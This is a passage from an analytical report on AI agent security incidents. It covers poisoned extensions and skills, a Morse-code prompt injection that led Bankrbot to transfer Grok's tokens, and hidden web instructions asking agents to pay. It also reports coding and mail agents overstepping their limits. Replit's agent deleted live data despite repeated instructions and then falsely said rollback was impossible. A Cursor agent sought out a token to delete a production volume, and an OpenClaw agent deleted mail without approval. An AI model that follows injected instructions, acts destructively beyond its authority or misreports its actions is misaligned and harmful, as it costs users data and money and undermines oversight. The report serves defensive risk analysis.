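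AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that the malicious code shipped with the extension but failed to run because of a syntax error. AWS concludes that the code changed nothing in any customer's environment, and a spokesperson told SC Media that "no customer resources were impacted". The company's first notice, on 23 July, mentioned only an "attempted" code modification. The 25 July version acknowledged that customers had received the code. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* also reports AWS's position that no customers lost data.

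AWS's denial has better support than the vendors' statements about EchoLeak, which depended on whether anyone had searched the right logs. AWS gives a reason why the code could not have worked, and outsiders can test it because the change was public and AWS published a fingerprint of the faulty release. The main gap is that developers who adapted their own copies could have fixed the error without noticing what the code did. AWS tells users of such copies to update as well. 404 Media also judged the risk of wiped computers to be low, although the hacker claimed to have had enough access to do much more damage.

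Even if the code had run, the agent might not have followed the instruction. But researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer had shown in October 2024 that hidden text in a PDF could get Claude's computer-use agent to delete a user's files, and coding agents have deleted production data with no attacker involved. Unlike hidden text in a document, the Amazon instruction would have come from an extension that the user had installed, so the agent would have had little reason to treat it as coming from an outsider.

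The case therefore gets grade 4 for the destruction of customers' data, which an attacker attempted without success, and grade 5 for AWS's loss of control over a release, which AWS confirms. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) reports nearly one million installations, but that is the total for the extension. The published accounts don't give the number of people who received version 1.84.0.

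Defences did little to limit the harm in either case. Cline's users were lucky that the attacker didn't choose to install something more harmful, and a mistake in the attacker's code spared Amazon's users. An analyst who judged the hazard's severity by the actual harm would rate both cases as minor, but either attacker could have used the same opening to deliver a working password stealer.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

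Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are add-ons available from the public marketplace ClawHub. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, reports that by 16 February the number of malicious skills had passed 824, out of more than 10,700 on the marketplace.

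Koi's earlier figures give a malicious share of 12%. Kasabji's summary puts the later share at about 20%, but 824 out of 10,700 is less than 8%. The 20% seems to come from a separate analysis by the security firm Bitdefender, which found about 900 malicious packages. For 900 to be a fifth of the total, the marketplace would have had to contain about 4,500 skills, so Bitdefender may have scanned it at a different time or counted differently. All these percentages are shares of the skills available, not of the skills people installed.

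Most of the malicious skills relied on the user more than on the agent. They posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and their instructions told the user to first install another component, which was malware. On Macs, it was usually Atomic macOS Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to servers. The agent still mattered in two ways, although the trick itself is arguably old. Its marketplace let anyone with a week-old GitHub account publish skills, and it kept its own keys in plain files, where this kind of malware could easily find them. Six of the 341 skills worked differently, including some with backdoors hidden in working code and some that stole credentials from OpenClaw's settings.

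The campaign was real and probably infected someone. But Kasabji gives no number of downloads or infections and names no victim, so the case gets grade 4 for now.

Kasabji's other large numbers are counts of OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach over the internet, which is a different problem. The internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 by 31 January, and the researcher Maor Dayan found 42,665, of which he verified 5,194 as vulnerable. Automated scans for weak installations began within hours of OpenClaw's first burst of publicity, which is good evidence of attempted attacks. Kasabji also writes that "enterprise spillover" is "confirmed", but the evidence is that Bitdefender's software found OpenClaw on company machines, which confirms that employees had installed it but not that anyone had taken it over.

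### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, Sundar described four OpenClaw cases for MITRE and called them "critical incidents". ATLAS classifies all four as exercises, and none has a confirmed loss caused by an attacker, but in two the researcher's work reached other people's systems.

In AML.CS0048, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the open internet, some without a password. Through these he could read the owners' keys for services such as Slack and Anthropic, and in at least one installation he gained full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran. The label "exercise" hides the fact that the installations belonged to other people. Kumar and colleagues note that a controlled test on a live system can still have a real consequence for a third party. Here, the owners should have replaced any key that O'Reilly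 had read, whatever his intentions. No account reports further harm to them, so grade 3 seems right, with a note about the access.

In AML.CS0049, O'Reilly published a skill with hidden instructions that made the agent run a command and contact his server. He used the access only to warn people. Sundar reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but ATLAS records only 16 different users who ran the skill in the first eight hours, at most 0.4% of the downloads. Sundar mentions the downloads together with weaknesses in the marketplace's interface that could create false trust in a skill, so O'Reilly may well have inflated the counter himself. This is the only case here with figures for both downloads and executions.

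The same ratio doesn't apply to Cline, because Cline's download count agrees with its normal traffic and its script ran during installation. O'Reilly's result is more useful as a warning that a marketplace's own counter can provide almost no evidence of use.

The other two cases are ordinary demonstrations. In AML.CS0050, the security firm DepthFirst showed that a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of OpenClaw and, through it, of the computer. The cause was a conventional software flaw, and a fix was available before the date ATLAS gives for the case. In AML.CS0051, HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. OpenClaw followed them and ran a script that added lasting instructions to OpenClaw's future prompts, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands. Both cases get grade 3, even though Sundar's report gives a few of the techniques the ATLAS label "realized".

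### LiteLLM

Developers can build agents on LiteLLM, open-source software that lets an application send requests to different companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process, and reports that customers who ran the official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were not affected. The maintainers later checked the previous 20 versions and found no signs of tampering (LiteLLM, 2026).

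At least one organization, FutureSearch, ran the malware. The security company Integrity360 writes that FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 UTC, after the code had crashed its system. That time is hard to reconcile with LiteLLM's statement that the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39, which would put their removal at about 11:19. FutureSearch may have installed its copy earlier and worked out the cause later. Anyone searching their own logs should cover the whole period until 16:00, by which time PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the packages.

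In August, another vendor, Corgea (2026), published much larger numbers. It cites an estimate that about 434,000 automated build pipelines and more than 2,500 organizations were exposed, and a separate StepSecurity count of 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organizations. StepSecurity's count covers a campaign from 19 to 24 March that also hit other software, and Corgea warns against attributing all the damage to LiteLLM.

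LiteLLM's own statements describe the malicious packages but report no losses through anyone's assistant or agent. The case is better left out of a tally of agent compromises for now, because LiteLLM's use in many AI systems isn't evidence that attackers used an agent or its access. If a company reports that the malware took an agent's keys from one of its servers, the case should be included.

### The counts for each case

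| Case | Type | Exposed | Downloads | Executions | Confirmed losses | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 | Incident | No count for the command-line tool | About 4,000 | Some, seen by Microsoft; no count | Unwanted software on users' machines; no data loss known | 5 for altered machines, 4 for prompt injection as the cause |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Incident | Nearly 1 million installations, all versions | No count for this version | None succeeded, according to AWS | AWS's control of a release; none among customers | 5 for the altered release, 4 for data destruction |
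| Malicious ClawHub skills | Incident | 341 skills on offer, later more than 824 | Unknown | Unknown | None named | 4 |
| AML.CS0048, open control panels | Exercise | Hundreds found by O'Reilly | Does not apply | Commands on at least one installation | None beyond the researcher's access | 3 |
| AML.CS0049, poisoned skill | Exercise | Unknown | More than 4,000, probably inflated | 16 users in eight hours | None | 3 |
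| AML.CS0050, malicious link | Exercise | Users of unpatched versions | Does not apply | Researchers' tests | None | 3 |
| AML.CS0051, malicious web page | Exercise | Unknown | Does not apply | Researchers' tests | None | 3 |
| LiteLLM (not counted as an agent compromise) | Incident | About 434,000 pipelines, not all through LiteLLM | Unknown | At least one, at FutureSearch | Control of two releases; one crashed system, second-hand | 5 for the altered releases |

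Most of the missing values are in the columns for downloads and executions. A registry can count downloads, but executions happen on users' machines, where usually only the owner or a security company with software installed there can see them. An analyst should leave these values blank rather than fill them with guesses like Koi's for postmark-mcp.

The hazard itself doesn't depend on those numbers. A developer at the freight company could have installed any of these packages, and one entry in its STPA list covers them all:

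- Loss L-2: loss of control over the company's own machines.
- Hazard H-3: a machine that holds company credentials runs code that nobody at the company has approved [L-1, L-2].
- Constraint C-3: such a machine must run only approved code; if other code runs, the system must detect it and cut off the credentials within its reach [H-3].

A company can meet part of C-3 by waiting before it installs new versions. Likhith recommends this, and StepSecurity sells a check that holds back new npm packages for two days by default. A two-day wait would have kept out Cline 2.3.0 and, if the company applied the same rule to Python packages, the bad LiteLLM versions. It would not have kept out Amazon Q 1.84.0, which had been available for six days when AWS identified the problem. Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem during the wait. StepSecurity's monitor found the Cline problem without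 running the package on a customer's machine, but FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because it had installed a bad version.

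## Money taken, and the cost of responding

On 4 May 2026, a cryptocurrency trading agent called Bankrbot sent a stranger tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000 because of a message in Morse code. The stranger hadn't stolen a password or planted any software. The agent's developer confirmed that a manipulated model led to the loss. Nobody has confirmed such a loss for EchoLeak or, so far, for Cline's release token. In February, another agent gave away tokens valued at $441,000 with no attacker involved. Both amounts are less certain than they look, and the cost of cleaning up after a compromise is even harder to determine.

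### The transfer that Grok relayed

Grok is the chatbot that the company xAI runs on the social network X. Bankrbot takes orders in ordinary language from posts on X, and its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, says that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. So anything Grok posted could count as an order from the wallet's owner.

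CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X and the public transaction record, without the attacker's original message, which had disappeared by then:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which apparently widened what the wallet could transfer.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok published a plain-English translation, which told Bankrbot to send 3 billion tokens of a currency called DRB.
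4. Bankrbot sent them.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* report that the attacker had given Grok the membership token. If so, an outsider could raise the privileges of someone else's agent by sending it a token. An analyst should ask who can expand an agent's permissions as well as who can use them.

Grok translated the text, roughly as it was asked to. Bankrbot made the costly mistake by treating a stranger's words as the account holder's once Grok had repeated them. This is David C's confused deputy problem, with a second model relaying the instruction. A filter that checked Bankrbot's input for suspicious text would have found only an ordinary payment order.

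Bankr had dealt with the problem before. Bankless reports that a user manipulated Grok in March 2025 to get about 4 ETH in trading fees out of the same kind of wallet, and that Bankr then announced its agent would no longer respond to Grok. According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of the agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, but the latest rewrite left it out. A hazard list should therefore keep hazards that already have a control, and record the control beside each one, so that whoever next rewrites the software knows what the control is for.

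#### How much was lost

Estimates of the tokens' value differ even within one page. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000 in its summary and about $155,000 to $180,000 in the explanation below it. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with DRB's community. On CryptoSlate's range of $155,000 to $200,000, the missing 20% would be worth $31,000 to $40,000 if the 80% refers to value at the time of the theft. It may not, because the AI Incident Database reports that the recipient quickly sold the tokens and that linked funds were later "returned or converted".

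Some reports call the missing 20% an informal bug bounty. A bounty is normally something the owner offers, so until DRB's community or Bankr agrees to one, the 20% is better recorded as a loss. The amount taken and the amount recovered should go in separate columns, because a net figure alone omits the amount taken. That amount is more useful for judging severity, since the recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation.

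The case gets grade 5, with a manipulated model as the route. The OECD's label of realized harm is right this time.

Bankr had another break-in that May. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that an attacker accessed 14 wallets and that Bankr paused transactions and promised to reimburse users in full. Bankr was still investigating, so the attack route should be recorded as "unknown" rather than assumed to be the Grok method again.

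### The $441,000 gift

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who had previously led AI work at Cline, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he had given it $50,000 in cryptocurrency to turn into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. Two days later, an X user asked it for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent had been sending small gifts to people who asked, and it tried to send another but instead sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens.

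Published accounts disagree about what caused the transfer. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported agent failures offline and tests whether models repeat them. The paper attributes the transfer to a token amount in the wrong unit. The figures in Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* fit that explanation. The agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000, a thousand times as many.

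Pash attributes the transfer to lost memory rather than a unit error, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. In this account, the agent's session crashed before it could save its working memory. After a restart, the agent still had its notes and still bought tokens to give away, but it had lost the information that it already owned a large stake. It bought a small amount, checked its balance, mistook the whole 52 million for the new purchase and sent it all.

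Pash's explanation is more likely. He could examine the agent's files, and his explanation accounts for why the agent sent everything in its wallet. If the cause had been an error of three decimal places, the amount sent would have matched the wallet's balance only by coincidence.

In the replication by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna, one of five current models tested, did not overpay in any of 60 repeated sessions. Only the older and much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the transfer. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make this mistake, but a model that handles units perfectly could still misread its balance after losing its memory, and a test built around units wouldn't show that.

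The size of the loss depends on the price an analyst picks:

- $441,788 was the tokens' market value at the time of the transfer, as Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, reports.
- $250,000 is Finance Magnates' figure, and close to the agent's own.
- About $40,000 is what the recipient got when he sold everything within fifteen minutes.
- Almost $550,000 is what the same tokens were worth later, after the publicity had raised the price.

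The recipient's $40,000 is 9% of the headline amount, most likely because there were too few buyers. Pash would have had the same problem selling at once, so $40,000 is a fairer estimate of the money involved, though he might have got more by selling slowly. SolanaFloor reports that trading fees and renewed interest had pushed the wallet's value back above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Some X users suspected a publicity stunt, but Godbole gives only circumstantial evidence for this.

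This was a no-attacker failure. If the story about the uncle was false, the recipient tricked the agent into giving him about $300, but he did nothing to cause the rest of the loss.

### Wallets and company payment agents

A company's payment agent may have the same weakness that mattered in the Grok case, which is that it reads text from strangers while it has authority to pay. But a bank can sometimes stop or recall a payment, whereas nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer, so recovering the money depends on the recipient, public pressure or the police. A company also usually keeps a list of approved suppliers and requires a second person to approve large invoices. Anyone can look up a blockchain transfer, but a company that pays a false invoice may not tell anyone.

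Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode and lists of permitted recipients, but account owners have to turn these controls on, and BeInCrypto reports that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. Companies can face the same problem when the owner of an agent account changes jobs.

The wallet cases therefore support putting the hazard on an enterprise list, but their amounts say little about what a company would lose. For the freight company, if its agent pays carriers' invoices, the lines would be:

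- Loss L-3: loss of money.
- Hazard H-4: the payment system sends money to a recipient, or in an amount, that nobody with authority has approved [L-3].
- Constraint C-4: software outside the model must check the recipient and amount of every payment before it leaves; if a wrong payment goes out, the system must detect it in time to attempt a recall [H-4].

H-4 covers both the Grok transfer and Lobstar Wilde's gift. Requiring a person's approval would meet much of C-4, but it can reduce how often an agent finishes its task. Wang and colleagues tested five models in 27 sessions each with a simulated user who had to confirm actions, and none of the models caused harm. But GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in only 7 of its 27 sessions (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence.

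### Web pages that ask agents to pay

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), the security company Zscaler describes web pages that attackers built to get money out of agents. One page poses as documentation for a programming library. In text hidden from human visitors, the attackers tell agents that they need a $3 licence key to fix an error and can pay by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same source that lead to similar pages.

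The report names no victim. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received only payments larger than the amount the page requested, which Zscaler thinks may come from earlier schemes. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* confirms that none matched that amount. This is decent evidence that nobody had paid into that wallet because of the page, but it doesn't cover card payments, which only the payment company and the account holder could count. The page also shows human visitors the same demand, so even a confirmed $3 payment wouldn't prove that an agent had paid.

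In its own tests, Zscaler got four of 26 models to pay: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test agent had a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Zscaler says the result demonstrates "measurable real-world impact", but it comes from a laboratory test of an agent that Zscaler had configured to show the most that could go wrong. The share of models that failed, 15%, is not the chance that a given company's agent would pay.

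Another page imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contains instructions for models to rank it as the official site. No model accepted the fake as official when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given the fake among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given the fake alone. For any theft to occur, a person would still have to trust the agent's recommendation and use the site.

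Zscaler documents working lures and successful tests, but no loss. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* nevertheless says that the two campaigns resulted in "financial losses" and that the harm was realized. The payment page gets grade 4 because an attacker put it online for real agents to find and nobody has established the outcome. The test payments get grade 2.

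Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects that the attackers asked for $1 to $5 to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. If he is right, a spending cap alone wouldn't satisfy C-4, though a list of approved recipients would stop the payment. Matching the low estimate for the Grok transfer would take 50,000 payments of $3, but each victim might never notice the loss.

| Case | Route | Amount | Recovery | Grade |
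|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer relayed by Grok | Manipulated model | $150,000–200,000 | 80%, according to Bankr | 5 |
| 14 Bankr wallets | Unknown | Not established | Bankr promised full reimbursement | 5 |
| Lobstar Wilde | None | $441,788 on paper, about $40,000 when sold | None reported; later income offset it | 5 |
| Zscaler's payment page | Manipulated model | None known | Does not apply | 4 |

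### What companies do after a compromise

More organizations have to respond to a compromise than have anything stolen. Google's figure of over 700 "potentially impacted" Drift customers is a better count of companies that had something to investigate than of thefts. Elastic had to check a Salesforce account that turned out to be unaffected, and Cloudflare had to replace tokens although it saw no misuse of them. When Bankr paused transactions because 14 wallets had been compromised, users whose wallets were untouched had to wait too.

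These accounts establish what people did, and an analyst who wants to know what it cost has to look elsewhere. Each kind of record has its own trap:

| Cost | Where an amount might appear | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and customer notice | Company filings, insurers' claims data | One figure may combine several incidents |
| Replacing credentials | Internal time records | Salaried staff do the work, so it may never get a figure |
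| Downtime | Company filings, credits to customers | Some delayed sales come back later |
| Legal claims | Court papers, settlements | A complaint gives the sum the claimant wants |
| Regulatory penalties | The regulator's decision | A fine may reflect the company's conduct more than anyone's loss |
| Reimbursement | The vendor's announcements | It moves the loss from customer to vendor, so counting both doubles it |

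Insurers' data has the advantage that claims are checked before they are paid. But it leaves out uninsured companies and losses below the deductible, and an insurer may record the Drift theft under stolen credentials without mentioning an agent. For Drift, Vercel, Cline and Amazon Q, the cost field should read "not established" until somebody has checked these records for the companies concerned, because a zero would imply that the records had been checked and showed no loss.

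### Why survey averages don't fill the gap

It is tempting to fill that field with the average from a survey of breach costs. Such surveys group together many kinds of AI-related breach. The Samsung employees who pasted code into ChatGPT could fall into that category, and so could the companies that GTG-1002 attacked with its own copy of Claude Code, though neither case is a compromise of a company's agent. Suppose that a share s of the breaches in a survey are compromises of agents, with an average cost of c, and that the others cost b on average. The survey's average is then

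A = s × c + (1 − s) × b.

Knowing only A isn't enough to work out c. If s is 5%, raising c from $100,000 to $10 million increases A by only $495,000, which a modest change in b would hide.

The answers also depend on what respondents believe happened. Cline's developers couldn't show whether their release token had been stolen through prompt injection, and Context.ai's first investigation missed the stolen tokens. Someone filling in a questionnaire months later is unlikely to know more. One Drift customer might blame AI for its breach while another blames a supplier, and the survey would then count the same theft in two categories.

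Averages also don't show how much losses vary between breaches. If nine companies each lose $100,000 and a tenth company loses $10 million, the average is $1.09 million, more than ten times what each of the nine lost.

A company can do better by pricing its own response, because it knows most of the quantities. A simple estimate is

R = n × t × w + F + k × m + d × v,

where n is the number of credentials the agent can reach, t the hours needed to replace each one, w the hourly cost of staff, F the investigators' fee, k the number of customers to notify, m the cost of each notice, d the days of downtime and v the loss per day. With numbers invented for the freight company, 40 credentials at two hours and $80 an hour cost $6,400. Investigators charge $50,000, notices to 3,000 customers at $2 each cost $6,000, and two days of downtime at $30,000 a day cost $60,000:

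R = 6,400 + 50,000 + 6,000 + 60,000 = $122,400.

Downtime and investigators make up 90% of this total, so the company would gain more from better estimates of those two than from timing key replacement. The total excludes legal claims and penalties because they depend on whose data leaked and on the contract terms. The company's lawyers can estimate a range for them, which should stay on a separate line so that one speculative figure doesn't dominate the total.

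## Deleted data and outages

Attackers have used agents' access to copy records, alter software and move money, but no account of the cases from Drift to the Grok transfer reports that an attacker destroyed a victim's data. It is not established whether an attacker has done so at another company. Wang and colleagues' catalogue doesn't settle this, because 10 of its 72 incidents with real harm had an attacker and 32 involved data loss, but anywhere from none to all of those 10 could have involved data loss.

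Defenders, not attackers, stopped the services that went down after compromises. For example, Bankr paused transactions, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. These interruptions count as losses, but their length depends more on the vendor's caution than on what the attacker did.

Agents have also deleted data when no attacker was involved. Four such cases from 2025 and 2026 are well documented, mostly by the people who lost the data.

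### Replit and SaaStr

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a database of 1,206 executive records and over 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything, including eleven times in capitals. SaaStr writes that the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty.

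The hazard was that the test version and the live application shared one database, which SaaStr hadn't realized. The agent needed access to change test data, and that access also let it delete live records. Nothing outside the model enforced Lemkin's instructions, and SaaStr found that Replit offered no way to enforce them.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible. LatestLY reproduces a post of 18 July in which he reports that the rollback worked, but he doesn't say how long it took. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, he lost around 100 hours of work in the incident. SaaStr reports that he had spent 100 hours building before the deletion, so an analyst shouldn't record those hours as lost without evidence that the work itself was gone.

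TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on 20 July and promised to separate the databases. Replit's documentation now says that the agent's sessions use a development database by default.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers data courses. He manages its servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. On 26 February 2026, he used Claude Code to add a second website to the same setup. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that Claude had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month.

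The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the live system and started building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform files, and the agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then proposed removing the duplicates with Terraform's destroy command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". The old file listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform, including its database with two and a half years of students' work and the automatic snapshots.

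The agent had permission to create and destroy infrastructure without Grigorev typing the commands. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account, and the platform was back about 24 hours after the deletion. The faster support he bought that night added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the security company Cyera, recommend requiring explicit approval for irreversible actions, which they say would cover most of the deletions they collected. But Grigorev read the agent's proposal to run the destroy command, found it logical and let it continue, so he would probably have approved it if asked. Approval works only if the person can see what the command will delete. Grigorev now reviews each plan himself, runs the commands by hand, and has switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.

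### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent looked for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so a single request deleted both.

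Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single project, but accepts that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because apart from a separate scheme for third-party applications, nothing Abdelwahab lists restricts a token to one kind of operation. A project token might still have been able to delete the volume.

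The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Writing more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer on whether recovery was possible. Railway, which keeps "disaster backups" at another site, later recovered all the data.

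The 30-hour outage in the OECD's summary probably comes from Crane's description of a "30-hour timeline", which runs from the deletion to his post. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, so the software was probably down for less than 30 hours, though the recent bookings were missing for longer.

Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is plausible, but the model produced it afterwards, when asked, and Replit's agent had given a false answer in the same situation. The request to Railway and the token's permissions are better evidence.

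### The OpenClaw mail deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but then deleted more than 200 e-mails from the real one.

The larger inbox was the hazard. Agents can hold only a limited amount of text, and OpenClaw makes room by shortening earlier material, in a step called compaction. Yue said that her instruction was lost this way, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Her test was unlikely to reveal the problem if the small inbox never filled the agent's memory. The agent had authority to delete mail without approval, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that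 hosted it.

According to the AI Incident Database, the agent "attempted" to delete e-mails. But in her own post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue describes watching it delete her inbox, so the deletion is well supported. She doesn't mention in the post whether she got the messages back.

| Case | Hazard the agent met | Authority it held | Recovered | Time |
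|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, SaaStr | Test and live versions shared a database | Change and delete live records | Database, by rollback | Not published |
| DataTalks.Club | An old state file listed the live system | Destroy all infrastructure in the file | Database, from Amazon's hidden snapshot | About 24 hours |
| PocketOS | A powerful token in an unrelated file; backups beside the data | Delete any volume in the account | All data, according to Railway | More than 30 hours |
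| OpenClaw mail | An inbox too long for the agent's memory | Delete mail without approval | Not established | Not established |

All four get grade 5, with "none" as the route. Other reported deletions need more care. Halamish and Tokarev attribute an AWS outage of about 13 hours to an internal agent that deleted and recreated part of a live environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to press coverage that Wang and colleagues cite. Both could be true, since the misconfigured controls may have let the agent delete the environment, but the agent's role should be recorded as disputed. Wang and colleagues also found a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's own investigation had blamed human error.

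### What an attacker could do with the same access

These accidents are relevant to the analysis of compromises because an attacker with the same credentials could give the same commands. PocketOS is the clearest example. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request, so a thief with the token would have got the same result. Malware like the Nx script searches developers' computers for such tokens, and its operator wouldn't need to manipulate the agent.

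The comparison with accidents is weaker if the attacker has to manipulate the model. In the accidents, deleting something looked to the model like a sensible part of the task, whereas a stranger's order to wipe a database might look out of place. Wang and colleagues found that five current models caused more harm in recreated accidents than in recreated prompt injections. A manipulated model could do the same damage, but it is less certain to do so.

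The accidents also leave the likelihood of an attack mostly open. It can be written as

P(loss) = P(access) × P(intent) × P(success),

where intent is the chance that an attacker with access wants to destroy something, and success is the chance that a destructive command then works. Accidents provide evidence about success only. Suppose that access has a probability of 2% and intent 10%. If the accidents persuade an analyst to raise success from 50% to 90%, the result goes from 0.10% to 0.18%. But if intent could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the result ranges from 0.018% to 0.9%, a factor of fifty that no number of accidents would narrow.

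The accidents are a better guide to severity, but data may be harder to recover after an attack. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS got their recent data back because their providers held copies that the customers couldn't see. An attacker with the same credentials might not have reached those copies either. But both owners noticed the deletion quickly and asked for help, and an attacker could choose a worse moment or delete the backups first, when nobody would notice. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, but a backup deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday would still be gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

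STPA asks for the worst case, so the analyst should assume permanent loss unless the company has tested a copy that the agent's credentials can't delete. For the freight company, whose agent updates shipment records, the lines would be:

- Loss L-4: loss of records or of the use of a working system.
- Hazard H-5: one credential within the agent's reach can delete the shipment records and every recent copy of them [L-4].
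- Constraint C-5: at least one recent copy must be beyond the reach of every such credential; if the records disappear, the company must detect it and restore them within a set time [H-5].

Grigorev's new arrangements meet much of C-5. He keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night an automated job restores the latest database backup and tests the copy with a query. The restore test matters because the snapshots he had been relying on disappeared with the database.

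### Whether attackers want to destroy anything

The lack of confirmed cases also doesn't show that attackers have no interest in destruction. Seven compromises described so far have a confirmed loss (Drift, Vercel, Nx, Cline, Amazon Q and the two at Bankr), and none is known to have destroyed customers' data. But even if 35% of attacks were destructive, a random sample of seven would include no destructive attacks about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05), and these seven aren't a random sample.

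Attackers who make money from data probably steal it more often than they destroy it. The intruder at Salesloft had access for months, and wiping a customer's records would have exposed the break-in immediately. Whoever offered Vercel's data for $2 million needed only a copy.

An attacker could profit from deleting data through extortion. Ransomware gangs make a victim's files unusable and charge for restoring them, and a thief who copied a database and then deleted the original could do the same. This is profitable only if the victim can't restore the data some other way. For the first 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had a three-month-old backup, customers waiting at rental counters and no promise of recovery. A company in that position might well pay a ransom. None of the seven compromises is known to have involved such a demand, so for now the scenario is grade 1 for agents, although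 this kind of extortion is well established elsewhere.

A saboteur doesn't need a payment or continued access. The Amazon Q Developer prompt, which reached users but failed to run, shows that at least one outsider was willing to tell an agent to wipe files. Their motive is less clear, because the instruction fits both an attempt to destroy data and an attempt to embarrass Amazon. A single attempt is also almost no evidence of how often others will try.

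Thieves may also delete small amounts of data to hide a theft. The Drift intruder deleted the export job after copying Cloudflare's support tickets, presumably for this reason. The freight company should therefore check for credentials that can erase logs, even if it considers sabotage unlikely.

An attack of this kind could also be catalogued as an accident. If injected text led an agent to delete a database, the provider would see only an authenticated request, as Railway did in the PocketOS case. An investigator who relied on that alone would record "no attacker". Before recording the route, investigators should check what the agent read in the hours before the deletion and whether anyone else had used the token.

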